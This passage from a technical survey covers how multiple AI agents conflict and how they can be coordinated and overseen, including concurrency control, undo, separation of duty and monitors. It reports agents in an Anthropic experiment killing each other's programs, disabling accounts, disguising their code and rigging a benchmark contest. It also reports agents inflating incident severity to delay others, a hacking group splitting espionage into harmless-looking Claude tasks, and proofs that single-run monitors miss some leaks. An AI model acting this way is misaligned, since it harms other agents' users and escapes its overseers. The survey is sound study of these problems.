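| Checking and retrying | 63.7 s | Right | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Right | 1.4 |

Without coordination, only 13% of attempts ended in a state that the agents could have produced by running one at a time in some order. Locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per attempt, which used up nearly all the time saved by working in parallel. Retrying was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens, while CoAgent used 1.15 times as many. The researchers chose tasks that conflict, so the 13% figure doesn't measure how often agents conflict in ordinary use.

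CoAgent's success rate was about 5% lower than when agents took turns. In five of its 100 attempts, an agent received the right notice but misjudged whether it mattered. Lyu and colleagues' proof that CoAgent's results are serializable assumes that agents judge every notice correctly. A serializable database doesn't need this assumption, because software compares the data and nobody has to decide whether a difference is important. An organisation that relies on approvals gives up a lot by accepting it, since the agent whose plan may be wrong also decides whether to change the plan. Lyu and colleagues expect the error rate to fall with stronger models, which is plausible, but they didn't test this.

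Treating every change as a conflict can block safe actions. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent about to publish a data snapshot that has passed validation. While the agent plans, an audit may update the snapshot's record, which is harmless, or the snapshot may fail a new validation, which makes publishing it unsafe. Both events change the record's version number. In tests on 16 kinds of infrastructure operation, a guard that compared version numbers blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe. A guard that checked the conditions for the action, such as whether the snapshot was still valid, blocked none of them. Neither guard let an unsafe action through as long as the written conditions covered the danger.

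This kind of guard doesn't depend on an agent's judgment, but somebody has to write its conditions. When Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that the conditions didn't cover, the guard missed all five. It would probably have missed the canary too, because a natural condition for A's repair is that the deployment still has the bad image, and that was true each time.

In one variant of the experiment, the guard used the version number that the agent put in its request instead of the one the software had recorded when the agent read the data. Some small models often wrote the wrong number, which sometimes happened to match the new version. The guard therefore accepted an unsafe action in 4.9% of decisions, compared with none when it used the recorded number.

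### Undoing actions on a live system

CoAgent's fourth rule works only if somebody has prepared a way to undo each action. The command that deleted a database doesn't contain enough information to restore it, so each CoAgent tool has three parts. The first saves whatever an undo would need, such as a full copy of the database. The second carries out the action, and the third reverses it. CoAgent may run the reversal at any time until the agent's work is final, so a person who approves the action is in effect approving its reversal too and should review both.

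Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, cannot be reversed. CoAgent holds these actions until every agent earlier in the order has finished. No earlier agent can then invalidate them, but the waiting agent loses the benefit of working in parallel.

Many actions can be only partly reversed. Deleting a canary returns the cluster to its earlier configuration, but any customers it served have already received its answers. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that every tool call declare how reversible it is, taking into account that an agent can't take back information it has disclosed. Before allowing a call, *POLAR* (2026) looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse it, and rejects the call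 if it is too hard to reverse.

Undoing a change is harder with several agents than with one. *POLAR* describes a repair system, STRATUS, that records its actions in a stack and reverses them starting with the most recent. Suppose one agent raises a service from two copies to five, and another then raises it to eight to handle a surge. If the first agent's work fails and the software restores the old value of two, it also erases the second agent's change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent returned to an earlier point can conflict with other agents. CoAgent handles this case by reversing the later agents' changes, undoing the failed one, and then restoring the later changes. However, a reversal can also fail, and the service may be short of capacity in the meantime.

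Few systems for long-running agents offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory and state, found a means of rolling back in only 27 of 435 works. The ability to undo effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion, was the rarest.

CoAgent's rules also require every tool to declare what it reads and changes. An ordinary command line can't do this because a single command may touch anything, so CoAgent uses a separate read-only agent to build tools for the others on request. Over 71 Kubernetes tasks, this agent built 25 tools. Twelve of them could change the cluster, and each of those had a working way to undo its changes. An agent with these tools solved 63 of the tasks, while one with a plain command line solved 45. With the ready-made tools, the agent could see where to look for faults, so this result is evidence that the tools are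 usable rather than that they prevent conflicts.

Incomplete declarations would leave gaps in the protection. Lyu and colleagues cite S-Bus, a system that tracked agents' reads through their web requests and missed 74% of the reads in a coding test.

### A study that recommends locking

Khan (2026) views locking more favourably in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, and recommends it when wasting a model run is worse than losing one agent's contribution. Khan looks mainly for *stale generation*, in which an agent reads a value, another agent changes it, and the first agent then commits work based on the old value. Khan used GPT-4o to run 100 sessions of each of three workloads under each method.

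| Workload | No control | Locking | Snapshot isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor and a reviewer change one document | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A planner hands a plan to an executor | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three agents report, prioritise and resolve a ticket | 33% | 0% | 3% |

The percentages are the share of sessions with a stale generation. They mostly reflect how Khan designed the workloads. In the first workload, for example, both agents had to read the document before either changed it.

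Khan's snapshot isolation is stricter than the ordinary kind because it checks whether the data an agent read is still current, but only if the agent also writes something. In the three sessions it missed, one agent wrote the ticket, a second read it and passed on a decision without writing to the shared store, and the first then revised the ticket. No check ran, so the decision went forward based on the old version. Serializable snapshot isolation closes this gap by also checking agents that only read. Khan recommends that method elsewhere in the same paper and finds that it has less overhead than locking, so the study's advice is less one-sided than its comment on locking suggests.

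Much of Khan's disagreement with Lyu and colleagues comes from what happens when an agent can't get a lock. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the agent waits, and an attempt counts as correct only if both tasks end properly. Khan's locking silently drops the operation. In the editing workload, it prevented the stale generation by dropping the reviewer's change in every session. In 700 scripted runs, locking dropped 285 operations, while snapshot isolation aborted 145.

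The studies also measure overhead differently. Khan mostly counts tokens, and an agent waiting for a lock uses none, whereas Lyu and colleagues also measure elapsed time. Even by Khan's measure, locking on the ticket workload used 62% more tokens than no control with GPT-4o and 124% more with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Retrying looks better in Khan's study because an abort repeats only one short piece of writing, while in the canary case it repeated an entire task. Khan varied the number of competing agents and found that the extra tokens rose in proportion to aborts. Token use rises by about 11% if one operation in ten aborts, and roughly doubles if nearly all of them do. Lyu and colleagues chose tasks that conflict almost every time. Retrying is therefore reasonable for short steps that seldom conflict, and a poor choice for long tasks on a busy cluster. Software could also switch between locking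 and retrying as it runs. *ATCC* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a database method that, according to *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), learns when to switch.

#### What the verified detector establishes

"Verified" in Khan's title refers to machine-checked proofs, which show, among other things, that the stale-generation detector reports a case exactly when a log of reads and writes meets the definition. This rules out programming mistakes in the detector, but it can't show that the log has recorded the right things. In the canary case, if the log tracked only individual deployments, the detector would find nothing, because A changed geo after B had created the canary. To catch the conflict, the log would also have to treat the list of deployments as a shared item, which A read and B then changed.

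Not every stale generation matters, either. Khan gave agents the newer value to see whether their decisions would change. Reviewer agents changed their decision in all 43 cases, engineers in 18 of 33, and editors in none of 100, because the text they were writing hardly depended on what they had read. This supports letting agents dismiss some conflicts, as CoAgent does, and suggests that the risk depends heavily on an agent's role.

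It is still unclear how often the problem occurs. Khan found no stale generation in 600 logs from existing multi-agent systems, few of which had agents reading and changing the same data. In a test of Letta, which lets agents share a block of memory, four agents added to the same plan at once, and 18 of their 24 additions were lost when other agents' versions overwrote them.

One of Khan's experiments shows that an agent's transcript can mislead people who rely on it to approve actions, because it can hide the order in which those actions took effect. The agent had to create a database, prepare it in three further steps and then send live traffic to it. It requested the five actions in that order, but LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, ran them at the same time, and each took effect when it finished. With simulated delays, traffic went to a database that didn't exist yet,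 but the transcript still listed the results in the order of the requests. Running the actions one at a time fixed the problem.

### Three agents told to migrate one backend

All these methods assume that the tasks are compatible, so that at least one order would be acceptable. Anthropic tested what happens when they aren't. Three agents running the same model each had to convert the same Python backend, the server side of an application, into another language. One was assigned Rust, one Go and one TypeScript, and none knew that the others had different targets. Anthropic did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

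The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work and took it for deliberate interference. They wrote scripts that repeatedly killed each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own code as another agent's. In one run, an Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust server identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's script would leave it alone.

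How the runs ended depended on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, meaning all three agents agreed on a way to stop. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours. But even with the more capable Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, in some runs an agent first locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce.

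Better coordination couldn't have satisfied all three instructions. In all six possible orders, the backend ends up in the last agent's language and the other two instructions fail. The second agent wouldn't find a Python backend to convert. Each result is still serializable, because it matches what the agents would have produced by taking turns. Lyu and colleagues exclude such cases from CoAgent's guarantee by assuming that every order gives each agent a suitable starting point. When an order doesn't, they consider the specification to be at fault. The agents could have learned about each other sooner from a CoAgent notice, but not which language to use.

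Eli's call waiting and call forwarding conflicted in the same way, and somebody had to choose between them. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents made the choice themselves by holding a contest to see which version of the backend performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it won. The other two agents gave up on what their users had asked for. The outcome was peaceful, but the backend's owner had no part in the decision. Three people who each approved one migration would have had no reason to object, but a person who saw all three instructions before the agents started would have noticed the conflict immediately.

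## Permissions that are harmless apart and harmful together

Organisations approve permissions as well as single actions, and a permission lets a person or agent act later without asking. Two permissions can each be harmless alone but together let their holders do something the organisation forbids. Banks and armies had rules against such combinations long before computer scientists wrote those rules down.

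### Separation of duty

*Separation of duty* requires several people to cooperate on a sensitive task, so that nobody can commit fraud alone. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007) define it as a requirement that no group of fewer than *k* users together hold all the permissions a task needs.

Their example is a purchase, which needs four permissions: to place orders, record invoices, confirm deliveries and authorise payments. The company wants at least three people to take part, so *k* is 3. Grace can confirm deliveries, Hugo can record invoices and Iris can place orders. An administrator then receives two requests, one to let Grace authorise payments and one to let Hugo place orders.

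| Requests granted | Grace | Hugo | Iris | Fewest people who can complete a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Deliveries | Invoices | Orders | Nobody can |
| Grace's | Deliveries, payments | Invoices | Orders | Three |
| Hugo's | Deliveries | Invoices, orders | Orders | Nobody can |
| Both | Deliveries, payments | Invoices, orders | Orders | Two |

The requests are jointly unsafe, because together they let Grace and Hugo complete a purchase without Iris.

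To catch this, the administrator has to check groups of people. With 1,000 users, that means checking each user alone for *k* = 2 (1,000 checks), every pair for *k* = 3 (about 500,000) and every group of four for *k* = 5 (about 41 billion). Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Small values of *k* are still manageable, and a rule that only has to stop one person from doing everything has *k* = 2.

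Many companies instead make certain roles *mutually exclusive*, so nobody may hold two of them. This company could do that with the roles for confirming deliveries, recording invoices and authorising payments. A purchase would then always take at least three people, and the administrator could check each request by looking at one person's roles. The drawback is that the company would refuse Grace's request even if Hugo had never made his.

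Somebody still has to choose exclusions that together enforce the intended rule. Li and colleagues proved that checking whether they do is also coNP-complete, even if each exclusion covers only two roles and *k* is 2. A correct set of exclusions can stop enforcing the rule when an administrator gives a role a new permission.

Checking only the permissions people hold now leaves another gap. Suppose Hugo places an order, loses the permission to place orders and then gains the permission to authorise payments. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. Some systems forbid a user to activate two conflicting roles in one session, but the user can end the session and start another with the other role. A *dynamic* rule closes both gaps by recording who performed each step of each purchase, so that Hugo could pay for any order except his own.

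*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) applies separation of duties to AI agents. The computer scientist Roger Needham observed in 1973 that a lock with two keys can withstand any single accident, deception or breach of trust. This protection is weaker if the two key holders are copies of one model, because a message that deceives one will probably deceive the other.

### The Chinese Wall policy

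A market analyst who advises an oil company learns its plans, so they shouldn't advise a competitor. Financial firms call the barrier between such clients a Chinese Wall. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned it into a rule that a computer can enforce. The system groups files by company and puts competing companies into the same *conflict class*. An analyst may open a company's files unless they have already opened those of another company in the same class.

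A new analyst can therefore start with any company's files. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst can still open Bank A's but not Oil Company B's. If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, Oil Company A's files would be off limits instead. The system has to record what each person has opened, because two analysts with the same job can need different answers to the same request.

Even if every analyst follows this rule, a secret can still cross the wall:

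1. One analyst, who has access to Oil Company A and Bank A, copies some of the oil company's data into the bank's files.
2. Another analyst, who has access to Oil Company B and Bank A, reads the bank's files.

Neither analyst opened two competitors' files, but the second one now knows about both oil companies. Brewer and Nash prevent this by letting a user write to a company's files only if the user can't read any other company's data, except data disguised so that nobody can identify the company. They proved that undisguised data then never leaves its own company's files. The rule is severe, since an analyst who has opened two clients' files can't write to either set.

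The policy can also leave a client without an analyst. If everyone at the firm chooses to work for Oil Company A, nobody is allowed to open Oil Company B's files. Each choice follows the policy, but together they break the reasonable requirement that every client has someone who can serve it, just as the two doctors' requests left nobody on call.

Brewer and Nash insist that the system keep one record of opened files for each human user. If it kept a separate record for each running program, a user could open one competitor's files with one program and the other's with a second. Similarly, if an employee started a separate agent for each oil company and the system treated each agent as a new analyst with no history, it would approve both agents' requests, and the employee could read both sets of results.

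### Two capabilities that unlock a third

Separation of duty starts from a list of the permissions a task needs. With AI agents, this list may be harder to write, because one capability can unlock another, which helps to unlock a third. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes such chains with rules under which whoever has every capability in a given set also gains another.

Suppose one agent has capability *a*, which is reading customer records, and another has capability *b*, which is sending messages outside the company. The forbidden capability *f* is sending customer records outside the company. The only rule is that *a* and *b* together give *f*. Let cl(*X*), the *closure* of *X*, be everything that an agent or group can obtain from the capabilities in *X* by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Then

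cl({*a*}) = {*a*}, cl({*b*}) = {*b*}, but cl({*a*, *b*}) = {*a*, *b*, *f*}.

Each agent is safe alone because neither closure contains *f*, but the pair is unsafe if the agents can pass data or work to each other. This example is the entire proof of Spera's main theorem, that combining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe one.

A graph of pairwise links can't represent the example. In such a graph, an arrow from *u* to *v* means that *u* alone is enough to obtain *v*. An arrow from *a* to *f* would wrongly imply that the first agent can send records outside the company by itself, and an arrow from *b* to *f* would wrongly imply the same of the second agent. With neither arrow, the graph would imply that even the two agents together can't reach *f*. More generally, every path to *f* starts from one capability, so if a group can reach *f* in the graph, one of its members can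 do so alone. Spera acknowledges that one can add an artificial point that means "both *a* and *b*". But that point must become active only when both capabilities are present, which no pairwise link can express.

This limitation concerns links between capabilities, not pairs of agents. A check of every pair of agents would catch *a* and *b* but would miss a forbidden capability that needs three agents.

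Spera's test for a group pools the capabilities of all its members. The group is unsafe if the pool contains a *minimal unsafe set*, which is an unsafe set that becomes safe when any one capability is removed. Listing all such sets in advance can be impractical. If *f* needs 20 things and there are two ways to obtain each, there are more than a million minimal unsafe sets. Computing the closure for the group an organisation plans to run is usually easier, and takes time roughly proportional to the total length of the rules. Neither method helps if nobody has written down the rule that *a* and *b* give *f*.

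Such joint requirements are common in ordinary work. Spera examined 900 records of agents using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks, and found at least one joint requirement in 42.6% of them. Most are probably harmless, as when an agent needs both a price and a visa check before it books a flight, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents combine into something dangerous.

#### How new the theorem is

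Spera presents the theorem as the first formal proof he knows of that safety fails to compose in this way, but that claim holds only for a narrow setting. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) credit a 1988 paper by McCullough with the finding that security properties need not compose, so a system made of secure parts may be insecure. Li and colleagues use a definition of separation of duty that already describes users whose permissions are dangerous only when pooled. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades.

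Li and colleagues' work on separation of duty assumes that holding some permissions never gives a user another one. Spera's rules drop that assumption, which makes them better suited to agents that gain new abilities by combining their tools. Other properties also fail to carry over from members to groups. For example, *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents can be collectively incorrigible even if each one is corrigible, meaning willing to let a person switch it off.

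Attackers have already carried out harmful operations by splitting them into tasks that look harmless individually. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how a hacking group used Claude to divide an espionage campaign into such tasks, which other Claude agents then carried out.

### Approving one agent's actions one at a time

*Per-action authorization* means deciding whether to allow each of an agent's tool calls without considering other calls or other agents. Pandey and colleagues study how this fails with a single agent working on a single task, so their results don't depend on agents interfering with each other. Adding more agents wouldn't remove the problem.

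One failure they examine concerns *cumulative consent*, a limit on how much an agent may disclose in total. Suppose a user lets an assistant reveal up to three calendar entries, and it reveals two to one colleague and two to another. As with the three purchases of $90, a guard that checks each message separately against the limit approves both, although together they reveal four entries.

Pandey and colleagues tested a calendar task of this kind with two small models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4. They ran each model 60 times with each of three guards and counted the runs in which the agent disclosed too much in total. Every action in these runs was permitted.

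| Guard | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Compares each action with the declared purpose | 20 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Keeps a running total of disclosures | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The purpose guard hardly helped, and the difference between 22 and 20 could easily be chance. Each disclosure served the purpose of the task, so there was nothing for that guard to catch. The guard with the running total blocked any action that would exceed the limit, and it blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs.

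Pandey and colleagues interpret the zero violations as what a working guard should produce, since it refuses to exceed the limit. The 22 failures without the guard are more informative, because nobody had attacked the agent or told it to disclose too much. Gemma-4 never failed, so the failure rate depends on the model.

Someone also has to set the limit and decide what counts towards it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) notes that guards based on fixed rules need very exact policies. If the user has two assistants and each guard keeps its own total, they could reveal three entries each. As with the Chinese Wall, the record has to follow the user. (Giving each assistant part of the limit in advance would also work.)

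### A violation that appears only when two runs are compared

A running total works because the excess is visible by the end of a single run. In another example from Pandey and colleagues, no single run contains anything wrong. A user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it reveal when the user is free or busy. The assistant can see why the user is busy, but the times it offers must not depend on those reasons.

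| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | The same, including 10 and 11 | The same, including 10 and 11 |
| Reason for a busy slot | An ordinary meeting | A confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Each offer is correct on its own, since both slots are free. But the two situations differ only in the confidential reason, so that reason must have affected the offer. A colleague who knew the assistant's habits could infer from an offer of slot 11 that the user has an interview.

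The rule can be written as follows. For a run *r*, let *q*(*r*) be the request, *v*(*r*) the information that the assistant may use in its answer, and *d*(*r*) what it discloses. For any two runs *r* and *r*′,

if *q*(*r*) = *q*(*r*′) and *v*(*r*) = *v*(*r*′), then *d*(*r*) = *d*(*r*′).

This is a *hyperproperty*, a condition on a set of runs rather than on each run separately. It isn't an invariant, because no state of the calendar or the outgoing message violates it. The second run can be a test that shows what the assistant would have offered if the reason had been different.

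#### Why a monitor that sees one run can't detect it

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violation of this rule. The proof is short:

1. If an assistant's entire behaviour consists of one run, that run can only be compared with itself. It makes the same disclosure as itself, so it satisfies the rule.
2. A monitor that raised an alarm about any single run would therefore be raising a false alarm about an assistant that behaves only that way.
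3. A monitor that never raises false alarms must accept every run, including both runs in the table.

A monitor that flags the offer of slot 11 would catch the leaking assistant, but it would also flag an honest one that always offers the later slot. A more intelligent monitor would have the same problem, because the offer looks identical in both cases.

The theorem depends on a strict definition of a false alarm. If the assistant's written reasoning included "avoid slot 10 because of the interview", a reviewer would have good reason to stop it after one run. Stopping it would still count as a false alarm, because the formal rule is based only on requests, permitted information and disclosures. The theorem therefore rules out certainty without false alarms, but reviewers can still have useful suspicions.

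Comparing two runs isn't always conclusive either. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, and an assistant that chose between slots 10 and 11 at random would leak nothing. So an auditor has to run the assistant many times with each reason and compare how often it offers each slot. There is no sign of a leak if it offers slot 10 in about half the runs either way, but there is if it offers slot 10 in 90% of runs with an ordinary meeting and 10% with an interview. No finite number of runs can rule out a very small difference.

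Pandey and colleagues ran such an audit on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no leak in 80 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.7%. Their first analysis had reported a leak, but when they read the raw output, they saw that the assistant had offered the same slots whatever the reason and that their software had counted a harmless difference in wording as a leak. Auditors therefore need to decide beforehand which differences count as leaks.

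### Nine models as judges

The theorem covers every monitor that sees a single run, but Pandey and colleagues also tested how language models behave as judges. They wrote ten versions of the scheduling example with different slots, reasons and wording, and gave each version to nine models three times. The models first judged the assistant's actions one at a time, and in a separate test they saw both runs together.

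The researchers added two controls. In the harmless one, the assistant offered the same slot in both runs, so nothing leaked. In the other, the assistant followed an instruction planted in a tool's output and forwarded information outside the company, which a judge should be able to recognise from that action alone.

| What the models judged | Cases in which they objected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Leaking runs, one action at a time | 0 for eight models; 3 for Kimi K2.6 |
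| Harmless runs, one action at a time | 0 for seven models; 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro; 1 for Kimi K2.6 |
| Obvious violation, one action at a time | 30 for all nine models |
| Leaking runs, both shown together | 30 for eight models; 17 for Llama 4 Maverick |

The obvious violation shows that the judges weren't simply approving everything. Kimi objected in 3 of 180 separate judgments, but it also objected in 1 of 180 judgments of harmless control actions, so its three objections probably reflect occasional caution.

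Llama's score shows that seeing both runs makes detection possible but doesn't guarantee it. The study reports no harmless control for the judges that saw both runs, so the scores of 30 out of 30 don't measure how often those judges would object to two runs that differ for a harmless reason. Such false alarms could matter a lot in a working system, because most differences between runs are probably harmless.

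Pandey and colleagues also rated six existing kinds of guard on eight types of failure, using the published designs rather than running the software. The two best designs covered seven types, and none of the six covered the scheduling leak. Having a person approve each tool call covered none of the types. That rating seems too harsh, because it depends on the person seeing only the current action. Someone who remembers what they asked the agent to do could at least notice an unrelated action.

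### Keeping the reason out of the assistant's view

There are three ways to detect the scheduling leak, each with a drawback. A guard can accept false alarms, for instance by blocking every offer the assistant makes after reading the reasons. An auditor can test the assistant with many made-up calendars before or between uses. Or the system can run the assistant a second time with a different reason and compare the offers before sending one. This last method, like a merge queue, works much better for a draft that is easy to discard than for a payment or a change to a live cluster.

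Prevention is simpler in this case. The system can give only the list of free and busy slots to the part of the assistant that writes the offer. The offer then can't depend on the reasons for the busy slots, and nobody has to approve or compare anything. According to Pandey and colleagues, this takes an extra run and prevents the assistant from making good use of the hidden information. For example, it couldn't leave the user an hour to recover after a difficult interview.

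### Permitted actions that harm another agent

When several agents share a system, a guard can check whether each action concerns something the agent is responsible for. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes between *technical permission*, meaning the platform won't stop an action, and *delegated scope*, the work somebody has assigned to the agent. An agent that coordinates security incidents may be able to change every incident in the queue even though it is responsible for only one. Kanchi argues that organisations can't close this gap by adjusting permissions, because permissions change too slowly to keep up with assignments, which change hourly.

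In Kanchi's experiment, two agents each had an incident to resolve before a deadline. Both needed the same escalation slot, which went to the incident with the higher severity. There was enough time for both to succeed, but an agent could delay the other by lowering the severity of the other's incident, which was outside its scope, or by overstating the severity of its own.

Kanchi tested two guards: a program that compared each action with the assignments, and a language model that judged each action before it took effect. Both blocked every action outside an agent's scope. In 14 or 15 of 40 runs without a guard, the other agent missed a deadline it could have met. With either guard, this happened in at most one run.

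Neither guard detected an agent that overstated its own incident. Agents must be able to raise the severity of their own incidents, and doing so causes a delay only when another agent needs the slot. To catch the abuse, a guard would need information on the incident's actual severity and on which other agents are waiting.

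## Dividing a rule so that each change can be approved alone

Kanchi's guards missed the overstated incidents because they had no information about the other agents. Some rules can be checked without that information. If separately valid changes can never combine to break a rule, each change can take effect as soon as its own check passes. When a rule lacks this property, an organisation can often replace it with stricter rules that have it, but this means refusing some harmless changes.

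### Invariant confluence

Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, worked out exactly when separate checks are enough. Suppose several servers each have a copy of the shared state. A server tests each transaction on its own copy, without contacting the others, and commits it if the result satisfies the invariant. The servers later merge their copies. For an account balance, merging keeps every deposit and withdrawal. If two copies start at 100, and one gains 20 while the other loses 30, the merged balance is 90.

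Let *D* ⊔ *E* be the result of merging states *D* and *E*. A set of transactions is *invariant confluent* with respect to an invariant *I* if

*I*(*D* ⊔ *E*) is true

for any two states *D* and *E* that the transactions can reach from a common starting state while passing only through valid states.

| Rule | Change | Confluent? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balance stays above a floor | Deposit | Yes | |
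| | Withdrawal | No | Two withdrawals of 60 from a balance of 100 |
| No two users have the same ID | A user chooses an ID | No | Stan and Mary both choose 5 |
| | The server chooses an ID from its own block of numbers | Yes | |
| Every employee's department exists | Add an employee | Yes | |
| | Delete a department | No | Another server adds an employee to it |
| | Delete a department and everyone in it | Yes | |
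| At least one user remains | Delete a user | No | Two servers each delete one of the last two users |

The last rule is another version of the hospital's on-call rule. The table also shows that confluence depends on both the rule and the change, so withdrawals can only be called safe or unsafe for a particular rule.

In every failing case that Bailis and colleagues encountered, a single pair of transactions was enough to show the failure, though they accept that unusual cases might need more. The three $90 purchases fit this pattern, even though every pair of them is within the daily cap of $250, because confluence covers every state the transactions can reach, including the one after the first purchase. From there, the second and third purchases each bring the total to $180, and merging them brings it to $270.

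#### The theorem and its proof

Bailis and colleagues consider four properties that a system might have:

1. Every copy always satisfies the invariant.
2. A server refuses a transaction only if the transaction cancels itself or would break the invariant on that server's copy.
3. Servers that can communicate eventually have the same data.
4. No transaction waits for another, so its progress depends only on the data it reads.

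Their theorem is that a system can have all four properties if and only if its transactions are invariant confluent. The theorem assumes that the starting state is valid and that the merged result doesn't depend on the order of the merges or on whether a server repeats one.

To prove the "if" half, suppose each server commits exactly those transactions that keep its own copy valid. Any two copies have then developed from a common start through valid steps, so by confluence their merge is valid too.

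For the other half, suppose the transactions are not confluent. Then from a common start they can reach two valid states, *D* and *E*, whose merge is invalid. Now suppose two servers lose their connection, and one runs the transactions that lead to *D* while the other runs those that lead to *E*. Each server has exactly the information it would have if the other were idle, so by property 2 it has to commit. When the connection returns, the servers have to merge their states by property 3, and the result breaks the invariant.

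This second half matters more for approval. A more intelligent checker wouldn't help, because the information it would need is on the other server. An organisation that wants to approve withdrawals safely has to give up one of the four properties.

#### How much coordination a business needs

Bailis and colleagues applied the test to TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates a wholesale supplier. Ten of its twelve invariants passed. The other two require each district's orders to have consecutive numbers, which two servers can't assign independently. The researchers therefore gave every order a temporary number and assigned the real one at the last moment, using a separate counter for each district. Each counter was on a single server, so servers never had to agree on a number.

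On eight servers, this design handled 640,000 new orders a second, compared with 40,000 for two-phase locking in the same software. Locking reached 87,000 when the researchers spread the data over more warehouses, which cut the design's advantage from 16 times to about seven times. On 200 servers, the design handled 12.7 million orders a second, about 25 times the best earlier result the researchers knew of. The eight-server comparison is fairer because the earlier results came from other systems.

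### Escrow: giving each agent part of a limit

Spending under a budget fails the confluence test, but an organisation can make it pass by dividing the budget into portions, a method called *escrow*. For example, a purchasing agent and a travel agent that share a budget of 100 could each get a portion of 50.

| Event | Purchasing portion | Travel portion | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 0 |
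| Purchasing asks to spend 60 and gets a refusal | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Travel transfers 10 to purchasing | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchasing spends 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Travel spends 10 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

The refusal in the second row was unnecessary, because travel needed only 10 and the total would have been 70. Escrow gives up the theorem's property 2. It refuses a request that would satisfy the real invariant, because the request breaks a stricter rule about one agent's portion.

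The last three columns add up to 100 in every row. Spending moves money from a portion to the total spent, and a transfer moves it between portions. As long as no portion goes below zero, the agents can't spend more than 100, whatever order they act in.

*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) uses this method in a counter that several data centres share. If the counter is at 40 and must not fall below 10, there are 30 *rights* to reduce it, and three data centres might get ten each. Only the data centre that holds a right can use it or give it away, so its own record of what it has used and given away is always current. News of rights sent by another centre may arrive late, so a centre may refuse a reduction it has the rights to make, but it never allows one that would take the counter below 10. The counter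 was much faster than one that coordinated all the data centres for every change.

The same idea works for the doctors. With two on call and a minimum of one, there is a single right to leave. If Alice has it, she can go off call without asking anyone, while Bob has to get the right from her first.

Small portions cause more refusals. If 20 agents have 5 each, none of them can spend 6, even though nobody has spent anything. Transfers help, but an agent that has to ask for one must coordinate with others again. Escrow also requires a quantity that can be divided. Heng's three settings, where *A* equals *B*, *B* equals *C* and *A* differs from *C*, have no total to divide.

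#### The original method

Escrow began as a way to reserve amounts from one shared record, without dividing it beforehand. O'Neil (1986), in *The Escrow Transactional Method*, gives an example with 100 items in stock:

1. Order 1 reserves 50.
2. Order 2 asks for 50, on condition that at least 20 remain. The database refuses, because nothing would remain if both orders went through.
3. Order 2 asks for 20 instead, on condition that at least 30 remain. The database accepts, because exactly 30 would remain.
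4. Order 1 asks for another 20. The database refuses, because only 10 would remain and it has already guaranteed order 2 that 30 will.

The database tracks the lowest and highest values that the stock could reach, depending on which outstanding orders go through. It accepts a request only if every earlier guarantee would still hold, whichever orders are completed or cancelled. Nothing like this protected the insurance approval that went out of date after a new claim.

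O'Neil designed the method partly for transactions that wait for people. A clerk can reserve ten gross of an item, tell the customer the price and wait for a decision while other clerks keep selling the rest. This suits a human approver, since no other request can spend the reserved money while the approver decides. Reservations leave less money idle than fixed portions do, but every request has to reach the shared record.

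### Promises about what each agent will do

With a portion of 50, purchasing promises to spend at most 50 and relies on travel to do the same. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* extends this to rules that aren't about amounts. Each agent guarantees something about its own behaviour, assuming the others keep their promises, and someone proves that the promises together imply the rule.

The approach grew out of attempts to prove that parallel programs are correct. Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, start with a separate proof for each program. Each proof contains assertions, which are statements that must be true at particular points in the program. The proofs can be combined if no step of one program can make an assertion in another program's proof false. For an assertion *P* and a step *a* of another program, the test is

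{*P* and pre(*a*)} *a* {*P*},

which means that if *P* is true and the other program is ready to take step *a*, then *P* is still true afterwards.

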